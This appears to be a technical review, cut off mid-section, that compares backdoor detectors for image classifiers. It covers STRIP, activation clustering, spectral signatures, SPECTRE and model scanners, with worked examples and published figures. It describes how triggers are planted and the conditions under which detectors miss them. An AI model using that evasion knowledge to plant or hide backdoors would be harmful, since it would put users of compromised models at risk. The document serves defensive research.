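# Backdoor detectors compared by attack type: what STRIP, activation clustering, spectral signatures, Neural Cleanse, ABS and EX-RAY miss

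## Backdoor attacks and the evidence a detector can inspect

A backdoor attack plants hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model. The model works as its owner expects on ordinary inputs, but gives an answer the attacker chose beforehand when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Many researchers call a backdoored model trojaned. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. The first backdoor attacks on neural networks appeared in 2017, and in 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced the TrojAI programme to detect them. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) judge detection feasible but not simple, because a technique that worked on images often failed on text.

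Only the attacker knows the trigger, so a detector has to look for some side effect of the backdoor. It misses attacks that lack that side effect.

### A sticker on a stop sign

The standard example is a patch attack on traffic signs. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to find US road signs and classify them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. They added images of stop signs with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to the training data and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The trained model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on signs without the square was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the same network trained without the altered images. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the model classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

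A buyer who tests this model on held-out pictures sees only the 89.3% average accuracy, because none of those pictures has a sticker. That average hides a drop in accuracy on clean speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 82.9%, and to 76.3% in a version whose sticker showed a bomb. A careful buyer might notice a drop of that size, but nothing about it would suggest a sticker. In a version with a flower sticker, average accuracy on clean pictures was slightly higher than that of the network without a backdoor. Retraining may not remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues adapted a backdoored US model to Swedish signs, using clean Swedish pictures, accuracy was 74.9% without the trigger and 61.6% with it.

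Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples and ordinary data poisoning. An adversarial example is an image with a small change calculated to make a clean model misclassify it. The attacker has to fit the change to the model, usually separately for each image. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) points out that a backdoor attacker can instead choose any convenient pattern and reuse it. Ordinary data poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy, which makes it noticeable.

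### Trigger, label rule and way in

Every backdoor attack combines a type of trigger, a labeling rule and a way of getting the backdoor into the model. These choices are largely separate.

For many triggers one formula covers the change to the picture. If x is the original image, t the attacker's pattern and m a weight between 0 and 1 at each pixel, the triggered image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · t

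With a patch trigger, m is 1 inside a small block and 0 everywhere else, so the block replaces what was under it. With a blending trigger, m has the same fractional value, say 0.2, over the whole picture, so the pattern shows through faintly. A feature-space trigger, such as a photo filter, a style or a slight warp of the image, does not fit the formula, because the change to each pixel depends on the picture and no fixed t can produce it. *FREEEAGLE* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also includes cases where the trigger is ordinary content, such as a green meadow behind a sheep. TrojAI's test teams used whole-image colour filters, and Reese and colleagues note that these challenge the assumption, common among detectors, that a trigger is compact.

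The label rule determines which label a triggered input gets. Under an all-to-one rule, every triggered input gets the same target label. A source-specific backdoor works only on inputs from certain classes. Under an all-to-all rule, the label depends on the true class. In a test on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues made a model classify a triggered 3 as a 4, a 4 as a 5 and so on, with success on more than 99% of triggered images. It is unclear whether the stop-sign model's backdoor is source-specific. Only stop signs were relabelled in its training data, but the reported results cover the sticker's effect on stop signs alone, so we don't know whether the sticker would also make the model classify a warning sign as a speed limit.

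Names for these backdoors vary between papers. An all-to-one backdoor may be called "global", "class-agnostic", "input-agnostic" or "universal". A source-specific one may be called "class-specific" or "class-conditional", and *Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) calls it "partial".

Attackers most often plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, as with the stop signs. An attacker who has a finished model but not its training data can use neuron hijacking, which involves tying a trigger to chosen internal neurons and retraining the model on substitute data. An attacker with access to the weights, the numbers set during training, can also change them directly. Surveys disagree about how much this method matters. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) leaves out direct changes as inflexible and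 of limited interest, whereas Reese and colleagues list weight poisoning as one of the main routes, alongside data poisoning and tampering with the network's architecture.

Blending, feature-space, all-to-all and neuron-hijacking attacks are overlapping categories, so one attack can belong to several. Blending and feature-space describe the trigger, all-to-all describes the labels, and neuron hijacking describes how the attacker plants the backdoor. The original neuron-hijacking attack, as *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes it, used a watermark spread over the whole image, which puts it close to the blending family too. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) tested its detector on digits that combined an all-to-all rule with a plain patch. A good result there does not settle how the same detector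 would do against an all-to-all attack with a photo filter as its trigger, so readers need to know which trigger was used to interpret a test against all-to-all attacks.

### What the defender holds

A defender can inspect the training set, the finished model or the inputs the model receives in use. Few defenders have access to all three, and which ones they have depends mostly on who trained the model.

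Activation clustering and spectral signatures are for a team that collects its own data, from the web or from crowdworkers, and trains its own model, so it can examine every sample. Both methods run the training images through the trained network and search each class for samples whose internal activations differ from the rest. Activation clustering needs no trusted data, but Chen and colleagues assume the attacker can alter training samples and their labels but not the training process or the final model.

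Someone who downloads or buys a model rarely gets the training data with it, so TrojAI concentrated on finished models. Neural Cleanse, ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) and EX-RAY all work on a finished model plus some clean pictures. For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest input change that makes the model predict that label. ABS stimulates single neurons to see whether one of them can determine the output. EX-RAY takes a trigger found by another scanner and tests whether an attacker planted it or two classes merely look alike. The maintainers of a model-sharing site may lack even a few clean pictures, as Fu and colleagues point out, and then none of the three methods can run.

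STRIP superimposes other images on each live input and checks whether the model's prediction stays suspiciously constant. It needs the model's output probabilities and some clean images, but no access to the weights. Because it tests live inputs, the owner has to put the model into service before knowing whether it is safe.

| Detector | What it flags | What the defender must hold |
|---|---|---|
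| Activation clustering | Training samples | The training set and a model trained on it |
| Spectral signatures | Training samples | The training set and a model trained on it |
| Neural Cleanse | Models | The model and clean images |
| ABS | Models | The model, with its internal activations, and a few clean images |
| EX-RAY | Models, by way of triggers that another scanner found | The model, clean images from every class and an upstream scanner |
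| STRIP | Live inputs | The model's outputs and clean images |

The assumptions behind these methods can contradict one another. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) assumes that an attacker who supplies the model will never hand over the poisoned training data, and therefore calls methods that need such data ineffective in its setting. Activation clustering assumes that the defender has the data and trains the model. Each assumption is true for some defenders. But the evidence a defender can access also limits what a detector can find, even in principle. If the attacker hijacked neurons in a finished model, the original training set is clean, so screening it will find nothing.

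### How papers count success and error

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that get the label the attacker intended. For a single target class, Guo and colleagues leave out images that already belong to that class, since these would count as successes even without a backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Older papers may report these measures under other names. For example, Gu and colleagues report an "error" of 0.56% on triggered digits in their all-to-all test, but they measured it against the attacker's labels, so the attack success rate is 99.44%.

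Poisoning rate is the share of training samples that the attacker has altered. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that 1% and 5% were the most common rates. The overall rate can be misleading because training-set detectors examine each class separately. For example, suppose an attacker alters 500 of 50,000 images in ten equal classes, a poisoning rate of 1%. If the attacker takes all 500 from nine of the classes and relabels them as the tenth, the tenth class then holds 5,500 images, 9.1% of them poisoned. If the 500 are instead spread evenly under an all-to-all rule, 1% of each class is poisoned. Neuron hijacking and direct changes to weights have no poisoning rate in this sense.

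A detector's false positive rate is the share of clean items it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of bad items it passes. Some papers instead report the complements, the true negative and true positive rates. STRIP uses terms from access control, calling the false positive rate the false rejection rate (a clean input is refused) and the false negative rate the false acceptance rate (a triggered input is let in).

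Changing the detector's alarm threshold reduces one error but increases the other, so either error rate is nearly useless on its own. On handwritten digits with a small square as the trigger, Gao and colleagues found that STRIP missed 0.75% of triggered inputs when they allowed it to reject 3% of clean ones. The share it missed rose to 1.1% when it could reject 2% of clean inputs, and to 1.85% when it could reject 1%.

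Researchers compare detectors without fixing a threshold by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under this ROC curve equals the chance that a randomly drawn bad item scores higher than a randomly drawn clean one. The area is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

TrojAI first scored entrants by cross entropy, which penalises a probability more the further it is from the truth. A detector that gave a clean model a 0.9 chance of being backdoored received a penalty of about 2.3, and one that gave it a 1.0 chance received an enormous penalty, although both had made the same wrong call. Reese and colleagues report that teams spent significant time calibrating their probabilities and learned to clip them. The programme then made the area under the curve its main score, but this measure includes thresholds that nobody would use. EX-RAY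 combined with ABS averaged an area of about 0.90 on TrojAI's models, and a buyer cannot work out from that number alone how many clean models the pair would reject at a workable threshold.

### Why one number cannot rank them all

STRIP's error rates are fractions of inputs, while a model scanner's are fractions of models. In the STRIP experiments, Gao and colleagues typically passed 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered pictures through a single backdoored model. Liu and colleagues count one false positive for each clean model wrongly flagged, and the second TrojAI round contained 552 clean models. A false positive rate of 1% therefore means that STRIP rejects one clean picture in a hundred for as long as the system runs, whereas the owner using a model scanner discards one clean model in a hundred. The difference is even greater for misses. If STRIP passes a triggered picture, the attacker succeeds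 once, but if a scanner passes a backdoored model, the attacker can use the backdoor with every triggered picture from then on.

Verdicts on inputs do not convert well into a verdict on the model. Suppose an owner rejects a model as soon as STRIP flags one input. At a false rejection rate of 1%, STRIP would flag about ten of 1,000 clean pictures given to a clean model, and if the errors are independent, the chance that it flags none is roughly one in 23,000. The owner would need a limit on the number of flags, and only a test on many models could measure that limit's error rates. By the same reasoning, a perfect score on thousands of pictures from one backdoored model is only one trial of how well the detector judges models.

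Training-set detectors add another unit of evaluation, the training sample. Even a low false negative rate can be too high if the remaining poisoned samples are enough to plant the backdoor again, so evaluations should report the attack success rate of a model retrained on the samples the detector kept. Abad and colleagues list the lack of standard metrics among the field's open problems. Their examples of less-used measures include the anomaly index, which Neural Cleanse uses to decide whether a model is backdoored.

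## Screening the training data: activation clustering and spectral signatures

When an attacker poisons training data, one label can cover different kinds of images. In the stop-sign attack, the speed-limit class contained both real speed-limit signs and stop signs with a yellow square. Activation clustering and spectral signatures assume that a network trained on such data forms different internal representations of the two groups, even though it gives them the same label. If this assumption holds, a defender can find the poisoned samples without knowing the trigger.

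Chen and colleagues expect poisoned and clean images with the same label to produce different activations because a triggered image keeps the features of its original class, which the network has learned to tell apart from the target class. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) attributes the separation to training, which strengthens the trigger's signal because the trigger alone predicts the label. When Chen and colleagues clustered the raw pixels of handwritten digits instead of the network's activations, with 10% of each class poisoned, they sorted only 58.6% of the images correctly.

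### Activation clustering step by step

1. Train the network on the suspect data as it stands.
2. Run every training image through the network and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output, as one vector per image.
3. Group the vectors by label.
4. Within each label, reduce each vector to about ten numbers with independent component analysis, which re-describes data as a few statistically independent components.
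5. Split the reduced vectors into two clusters with k-means. This algorithm places two centres, assigns each point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its points and repeats until nothing changes.
6. Decide whether one of the clusters is poison.

The last step is necessary because k-means also splits a clean class into two clusters. Chen and colleagues offer three tests. The one that requires the least computation compares the clusters' sizes. A clean class tends to split roughly in half, while a poisoned one splits into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one. A defender who believes that at most a share p of any class is poisoned flags any cluster that makes up less than p of its class.

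Another test uses the silhouette score. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and b its average distance to the points in the other cluster. The point's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score of the split is the average over all points. A value near 1 means two well-separated groups, and a value near 0 means that the split is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues suggest an alarm threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 when the defender has no clean data to calibrate on.

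The test that needs the most computation retrains the network without the suspect cluster, then uses the new network to classify that cluster. If the images are clean, most should still get their training label. If they are stop signs with stickers, the new network should classify most of them as stop signs, because it never learned the sticker. The defender divides the number of images that get their training label by the number that get the most common other label, and treats a ratio below 1 as a sign of poison.

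### Spectral signatures step by step

Spectral signatures gives each training image an outlier score instead of splitting each class into clusters. For each label, it takes the n training images with that label and computes R(xᵢ), a vector from one of the network's later layers that represents image xᵢ.

1. Compute the mean representation, r = (1/n) · Σ R(xᵢ).
2. Subtract it from each representation and stack the results as the rows of a matrix M.
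3. Find v, the top right singular vector of M. This is the direction along which the centred representations vary most.
4. Score each image by its squared projection on that direction, τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − r) · v)².
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images the defender thinks possible.
6. When every label has gone through these steps, retrain the network from scratch on what remains.

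The method depends on v pointing from the clean group towards the poisoned one. Suppose a share ε of the class is poisoned and the two groups' means lie a distance d apart. Along the line between the means, the variance of the whole class is

(1 − ε) · clean variance + ε · poisoned variance + ε(1 − ε) · d²

The last term is the poison's contribution. If it is large compared with the natural spread of the class, the direction of greatest variance, v, runs close to that line, and the poisoned images lie far out along it. If it is small, v follows some ordinary difference among clean images, such as the angle of the photograph, and the scores are little help in finding the poisoned images.

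Tran and colleagues prove that the separation works when d² ≥ 6σ²/ε, where d is the distance between the two groups' means, ε is the fraction of the class that is poisoned, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. With 10% of the class poisoned, the guarantee requires the means to be at least 7.7σ apart. The required distance rises to 11σ at 5% and 24σ at 1%. The method can also succeed at smaller distances, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

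K-means depends on the same quantity. It tries to choose the split that most reduces the total squared distance to the cluster centres, and separating the poison from the clean points reduces that total by n · ε(1 − ε) · d². When the poison is scarce or close to the clean points, splitting up the clean images can reduce the total more.

### Ten points worked through both methods

Suppose the network represents each image by two numbers, and one label has eight clean images and two poisoned ones. The table lists the images in pairs that differ only in the sign of the second number.

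| Points | Kind | Cluster | Outlier score | Score after stretching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 1), (−2, −1) | Clean | A | 4 | 9 |
| (0, 1), (0, −1) | Clean | A | 0 | 9 |
| (−1, 2), (−1, −2) | Clean | A | 1 | 36 |
| (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | Clean | A | 1 | 9 |
| (4, 1), (4, −1) | Poisoned | B | 16 | 9 |

The activations here have only two dimensions, so activation clustering can skip dimensionality reduction and run k-means directly. If the starting centres are (−2, 1) and (4, 1), every clean point is nearer the first and both poisoned points are nearer the second. The centres then move to (−1, 0) and (4, 0), no point changes cluster, and the algorithm stops. The clusters hold 80% and 20% of the points, and the silhouette score is 0.60. The eight clean points alone would split four and four, with a silhouette score of 0.51. Cluster size is therefore a clearer sign of poisoning here than the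 silhouette score. A silhouette threshold of 0.15 would flag the clean class as well, so a threshold found on one kind of data may not suit another.

For spectral signatures, the mean of all ten points is (0, 0). The variance is 4.4 along the first axis and 1.6 along the second, so v is the first axis and each point's score is the square of its first coordinate. The distance between the groups accounts for 0.2 × 0.8 × 5² = 4 of the 4.4. A defender who allows for two poisoned images removes three images: both poisoned ones and one of the two clean ones that scored 4.

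Suppose the clean images varied much more in some harmless way, so that the second coordinate of every point is multiplied by three. The poisoned points stay as far from the clean mean along the first axis as before, but the variance along the second axis rises to 14.4 and v turns toward that axis. Two clean points now have the highest scores in the last column, and the poisoned points score the same as the other six. Plain k-means also fails, because it splits the class into upper and lower halves with one poisoned point in each. Independent component analysis usually rescales its components to equal spread, which gives the full activation clustering method some protection.

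### What the original experiments showed

Chen and colleagues' main test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a patch trigger and the same all-to-all label shift as Gu and colleagues' digit test. With 10% of each class poisoned, activation clustering put 99.97% of the images in the right cluster, and no class fell below 99.89%. The method can therefore work against all-to-all attacks. However, this was an easy all-to-all test because each class received a large amount of poison from only one other class.

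The method also sorted every image correctly on LISA, a set of US traffic signs, with 15% and 33% of the data poisoned, and every film review correctly with 10% poisoned. When 10% or less of LISA was poisoned, the model did not learn the backdoor, so detection could not be tested.

Deciding which clusters were poisoned was harder than forming them. Chen and colleagues compared ten poisoned classes with clean versions of the same classes. The retraining test separated them completely, with ratios of at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones. The silhouette scores overlapped, ranging from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones. A threshold just above 0.11 would raise no false alarms but miss two of the ten poisoned classes. Cluster size could also be misleading, since the clean class of 4s split 30 to 70, nearly the same as the poisoned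 warning-sign class, which split 29 to 71.

Tran and colleagues used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small photographs in each of ten classes. They put patch triggers, some of them single pixels, on images from one class and relabelled those images as another class. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to the target class, which they report as 5% and 10% of the clean images in that class. These are only about 0.5% and 1% of the whole training set, far below the 10% in the digit test.

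In the eight settings of the main results, one round of removal left between 0 and 57 poisoned images when there were 250 to start with, and between 0 and 7 when there were 500. After retraining, attack success was within one percentage point of the rate at which a clean network makes the same mistake. The method did worst where the network had learned the backdoor least well. The setting with 57 images left had an attack success rate of 74.2% before removal, while every setting above 97% had none left. This fits the idea that training strengthens the trigger's signal, and suggests that a partly learned backdoor is harder to find than a well-learned one.

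### Choices the defender has to make

Activation clustering and spectral signatures each worked in a test on a class with natural subgroups, where the poison made up at least 5% of the class. Activation clustering uses k-means to split a class in two, so in a class such as warning signs, which can show pedestrians, traffic lights or road dips, the split could follow the subgroups instead of the poison. Chen and colleagues tested this by merging 7s, 8s and 9s into one class and poisoning it with 4s, 5s and 6s, and the method still sorted 99.9% of the images correctly. They attributed this to the network having no reason to learn differences within a class. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class of pets, and spectral signatures removed every poisoned car from it. Neither experiment tried a smaller share of poison, which would contribute less to the variance.

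Spectral signatures and the size test both need an estimate of how many samples are poisoned, and the defender rarely has a good one. Suppose a class holds 250 poisoned images and the defender allows for 100. Spectral signatures removes 1.5 times the allowance, or 150 images, so at least 100 poisoned ones stay. If the estimate is too high, the method discards more clean images. As Tran and colleagues define the procedure, it also removes the same number from every label, including labels without any poison. On CIFAR-10, an allowance of 250 means removing 375 images from each of ten classes. At least 3,500 of those 3,750 images are clean, which is 7% of the training set. In their experiments, accuracy on clean images hardly changed, but CIFAR-10 has thousands of images per class to spare.

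Spectral signatures also never reports a dataset as clean, because it removes its quota of examples from every dataset. To judge whether the data is poisoned, a defender has to check for a distinct group of top scores or inspect the removed images. Chen and colleagues also recommend inspecting the clusters that activation clustering produces. A mosaic of the small cluster in the speed-limit class showed stop signs with stickers. In the film reviews, the most typical words in a cluster of 479 negative reviews included "good", "fun" and the trigger itself.

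Removing most of the poisoned samples may not be enough, and how many can safely remain depends on the attack. *Just Rotate it* (2022) uses a rotation of the image as the trigger. Spectral signatures removed about 75% of its poisoned samples, but attack success after retraining was still about 42%. In Tran and colleagues' worst case, the method removed a similar share, 193 of 250, and attack success fell to 2%.

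### Scarce poison and SPECTRE

The stretched example above is close to what happens in real networks when poison is scarce. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found that the direction separating poison from clean data often has little variance, so the poison does not stand out along the top direction. They therefore rescale the representations so that the clean data has the same spread in every direction, which is called whitening. In the stretched example, the clean points have a standard deviation of about 0.7 along the first axis and 4.0 along the second. After centring on the clean mean and dividing each axis by its standard deviation, the poisoned points lie 7.1 units out along the first axis, while no clean point is more than about 1.5 units out along either.

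The defender does not know which points are clean. Whitening with the covariance of all ten points would make the total variance equal in every direction, so no direction would stand out. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, which estimates the mean and covariance of the clean majority even when a small share of the data is corrupt. In a test with a single-pixel trigger, the full method removed 124 of 125 poisoned images. Whitening with the ordinary covariance removed 51, and using no whitening removed none.

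Robust estimation needs far more samples than dimensions, and a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images with 4,096-dimensional representations. SPECTRE first projects the data onto its top k directions, choosing k automatically. It then scores each whitened representation h by

τ = hᵀQh / trace(Q), with Q = exp(α(S − I) / (‖S‖ − 1))

where S is the covariance of the whitened data, ‖S‖ its largest eigenvalue and I the identity matrix. Q gives more weight to directions whose variance stands out above 1. With α = 0 every direction counts equally, and with a very large α only the top one counts. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, because poison sometimes spreads over several directions. With 500 poisoned images and a single-pixel trigger, scoring by the top direction alone left 118 of them in the data, and α = 4 left none.

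They compared attack success after filtering and retraining on CIFAR-10, again with a single-pixel trigger:

| Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Two-way k-means | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, filtering with spectral signatures made the backdoor stronger because it removed clean images and left the poisoned ones. Detection can also drop abruptly. In another test, where the poisoned images had correct labels, spectral signatures removed all 250 poisoned images in one setting but only 1 of 125 in the next.

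The results at 250 images conflict with those of Tran and colleagues, who had removed most or all of the poison from the same dataset at the same rate. Hayase and colleagues relabelled trucks as deer, a pair the earlier tests did not include. The conflicting results suggest that success near this rate depends on the classes and trigger. The k-means column only partly tests activation clustering, because Hayase and colleagues specified which cluster to use but then removed a random selection from it, up to the same quota as the other methods. A large mixed cluster would therefore lose mostly clean images.

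SPECTRE still needs the training data and an estimate of the poisoned share. It also identifies a single label as the target and cleans only that label, so it cannot clean a dataset poisoned under an all-to-all rule. It identified the correct label in every experiment where attack success exceeded 33%. However, it does not work on every dataset. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on small synthetic training sets condensed from larger ones. SPECTRE performed well on SVHN (house numbers), but its accuracy never exceeded 50% on STL10 (object photographs), even though the testers had specified which class to check.

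### Larger datasets and weaker separation

Abad and colleagues tested spectral signatures with its default settings against five attacks on four network architectures. On CIFAR-100, average attack success after the defence was 41.4% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, 63.5% at 1%, 79.6% at 5% and 95.3% at 20%. Without a defence, average success across all rates was roughly 74%, so the defence achieved little overall. The lower success at low poisoning rates may partly reflect weaker attacks.

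Poison is harder to remove from CIFAR-100 when there is more of it, because each class has only 500 images. If an attacker alters 1% of the 50,000 images and gives them all one label, about half of that class is poison. At 5%, the poison outnumbers the clean images five to one, and the clean images become the outliers. This breaks two assumptions: Tran and colleagues' proof assumes that less than half of a class is poisoned, and Chen and colleagues treat the smaller cluster as the poisoned one.

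Abad and colleagues also measured how the defence affected accuracy when there was no attack. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy averaged 69.1% after the defence, compared with about 80% for undefended networks. On ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes, it fell from about 69% to 0.1%. They note that default settings probably understate what some defences could do. The near-total loss of accuracy on ImageNet-1K suggests a badly scaled removal quota more than a flaw in the idea, but a defender without a known attack to tune on would start from the same defaults.

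Better settings do not help if the poisoned samples do not separate from the clean ones. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured this separation with the silhouette score between known poisoned and known clean samples. They first reduced the representations to two dimensions, so their scores are not comparable with Chen and colleagues' thresholds. For a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, the score was 0.507 at a poisoning rate of 5% and 0.355 at 0.3%, with 100% attack success at both. On Tiny-ImageNet, the score rose from 0.295 to 0.463 as the rate fell, so less poison does not always weaken separation, but it does make the poisoned cluster smaller, and k-means can overlook a small cluster. Separation also depends on the architecture. In a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the patch attack succeeded every time with a score of only 0.263.

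Some scores are low because the attack failed to implant a working backdoor. One attack scored 0.058 on CIFAR-100 but succeeded on only 3% of triggered images. Working backdoors can also score low. Narcissus, an attack in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels, scored −0.007 on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 0.3% and succeeded 98.9% of the time. Its poisoned and clean samples were completely mixed, so a backdoor can work without separation between the two. Some attackers train specifically to reduce this separation.

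*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) had already reported that spectral signatures missed most of the poisoned images in its tests. The testers knew which class was poisoned and had the method flag 135 images in it, though only 100 were poisoned. For most pairs of classes, the method found none of the poisoned images, and in its best case it found almost half.

Clean classes can also look poisoned. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering to unpoisoned networks, using triggers that happened to work on them. Many sets of clean images had higher silhouette scores than sets that included triggered ones. Activation clustering was not designed for this case, because the training data contained no triggered images. Still, the overlap is a reason to calibrate the threshold on trusted data, or to use the retraining test, before discarding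 a cluster.

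## Screening live inputs: STRIP

STRIP (strong intentional perturbation) checks each picture sent to a deployed model, so the model's owner can use it without the training set. It overlays other pictures on the input. If the input is clean, this should make the model's prediction uncertain. If the input contains a trigger, the model should still predict the attacker's label with confidence.

Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a handwritten 8. When they blended it with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 in turn, a backdoored model's predictions varied widely. They then added the trigger, a small square, to the corner of the 8 and blended in the same four digits. The model predicted 7, the attacker's target label, every time.

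### From one picture to an entropy score

1. Draw N clean images at random from a held-out set.
2. Blend each of them with the incoming picture to make N altered copies.
3. Run the copies through the model and record the probability it gives each label for each copy.
4. Compute the Shannon entropy of each copy's probabilities and average the N results.
5. Flag the incoming picture if the average is at or below a threshold.

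Shannon entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain a set of probabilities is. If the model gives copy n a probability yₙᵢ of belonging to label i, the picture's score is

H = (1/N) · Σₙ Hₙ, where Hₙ = −Σᵢ yₙᵢ · log₂ yₙᵢ

If the model spreads its prediction for a copy evenly over four labels, the entropy is 4 × (0.25 × 2) = 2 bits. If it gives 0.99 to one label and 0.01 to another, the entropy is 0.014 + 0.066, or about 0.08 bits. A picture scores 2 if all its copies are like the first case and 0.08 if they are all like the second, so any threshold between those scores would separate the two kinds of picture.

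Gao and colleagues describe the score as the randomness of the predicted classes, but the formula averages the uncertainty within each prediction and ignores disagreement between predictions. If the model gave four blended copies of a clean picture four different labels, each with probability 0.99, the score would still be about 0.08, and STRIP would treat the picture as triggered. The method therefore depends on blending to lower the model's confidence on clean pictures. If the model stays confident, clean and triggered scores are closer together and harder to separate with a threshold.

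### Setting the threshold without a trigger

The defender has no triggered images to calibrate on, so must set the threshold using clean ones. Gao and colleagues run clean images through STRIP, assume their scores follow a normal distribution, and choose the false rejection rate they can tolerate. In one test on CIFAR-10, clean scores had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. Rejecting the lowest 1% of clean scores puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, at about 0.27 (the paper reports 0.28, presumably from unrounded figures).

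Entropy cannot be negative, so the normal approximation fails when scores lie close to zero. For handwritten digits with a square trigger, the threshold for a false rejection rate of 0.05% was negative, so it could never flag an input. A defender can avoid assuming a normal distribution by setting the threshold at the 1st percentile of the clean scores, but with 100 clean images that threshold depends on a single image.

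The main tests used N = 100. GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The table gives results at a 1% false rejection rate.

| Dataset | Trigger | Mean clean score | Threshold | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small square | 0.196 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| MNIST | Heart, as large as the image | 0.189 | 0.0235 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small pattern | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Large pattern | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0% |
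| GTSRB | Small pattern | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0% |

The picture that scored 0.08 in the example would fall well below both CIFAR-10 thresholds, almost exactly on the GTSRB threshold, and above both MNIST thresholds, where STRIP would accept it. Each threshold therefore applies only to one model and one kind of data.

Gao and colleagues summarise their false acceptance rate as below 1%, which is true of the average but not of the square trigger. The zero rates are more convincing than most perfect scores on small tests because the clean and triggered scores were far apart. With the small pattern on CIFAR-10, the lowest clean score was 0.029 bits and the highest triggered score was less than a hundred-millionth of a bit. Even so, finding no misses in 2,000 triggered pictures is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.15%.

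STRIP also worked when one model had several triggers, since it tests each picture separately. When Gao and colleagues planted ten triggers for ten different labels, the highest false acceptance rate was 0.1%. On a weaker network with two convolutional layers and 70% clean accuracy, STRIP accepted 0.6% of triggered pictures at a false rejection rate of 1%, whereas it accepted none on an eight-layer network. The model did not assign the attacker's label to most of the triggered pictures that STRIP accepted, so the false acceptance rate can overstate the number of successful attacks.

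### What the trigger has to do

STRIP relies on two assumptions about the trigger. It must survive superimposition, and it must force one label whatever else is in the picture.

Blending two images weakens any trigger in them. At equal weights, a white square on a black background keeps only half its contrast. For STRIP to work, the model has to respond to the weakened trigger as it did to the original, which is harder if the trigger was faint to begin with. Whether it does seems to vary between models, even with an ordinary patch. Three later papers tested STRIP on CIFAR-10 against the BadNets patch attack. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.989, *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reported 0.931, and *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported 0.641. When Hou and colleagues varied the poisoning rate between 2% and 10%, the area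 moved between 0.769 and 0.931 with no steady trend. All three teams were proposing rival detectors and so had little reason to tune STRIP, but a defender who runs the released code with its defaults isn't tuning it either.

Published results for STRIP disagree most on traffic signs. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) tested STRIP at a false rejection rate of 3% on a GTSRB model with a Post-it note as the trigger. The attack was all-to-one, the kind STRIP is meant to detect, and succeeded on 99.8% of triggered images. STRIP missed all the triggered images, whereas it had missed none in Gao and colleagues' tests on the same dataset. Veldanda and Garg do not explain the result. Blending may have obscured the note, but nobody has shown this. STRIP did better in their face recognition tests, missing 10.3% of faces with the trigger sunglasses and 18.4%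 of those with the trigger lipstick.

The second assumption rules out triggers whose effect depends on the true class. Once blending has obscured that class, the model's predictions are about as uncertain as they would be for a clean picture. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limit for source-specific backdoors and place them outside their threat model, but they did test one on CIFAR-10, with a trigger that made the model label pictures from seven of the ten classes as horses. It worked on 98.2% of pictures from those classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. A triggered cat blended with a ship has features of a class on which the trigger works and of one on which it usually fails. The scores of triggered pictures still had a different distribution from those of clean ones, so someone with known triggered pictures could have told the groups apart, but a defender who sets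 the threshold from clean pictures has no triggered ones. Veldanda and Garg found that STRIP also does poorly against all-to-all attacks, missing 99.2% of triggered pictures.

### Paying for every picture and waiting for an attack

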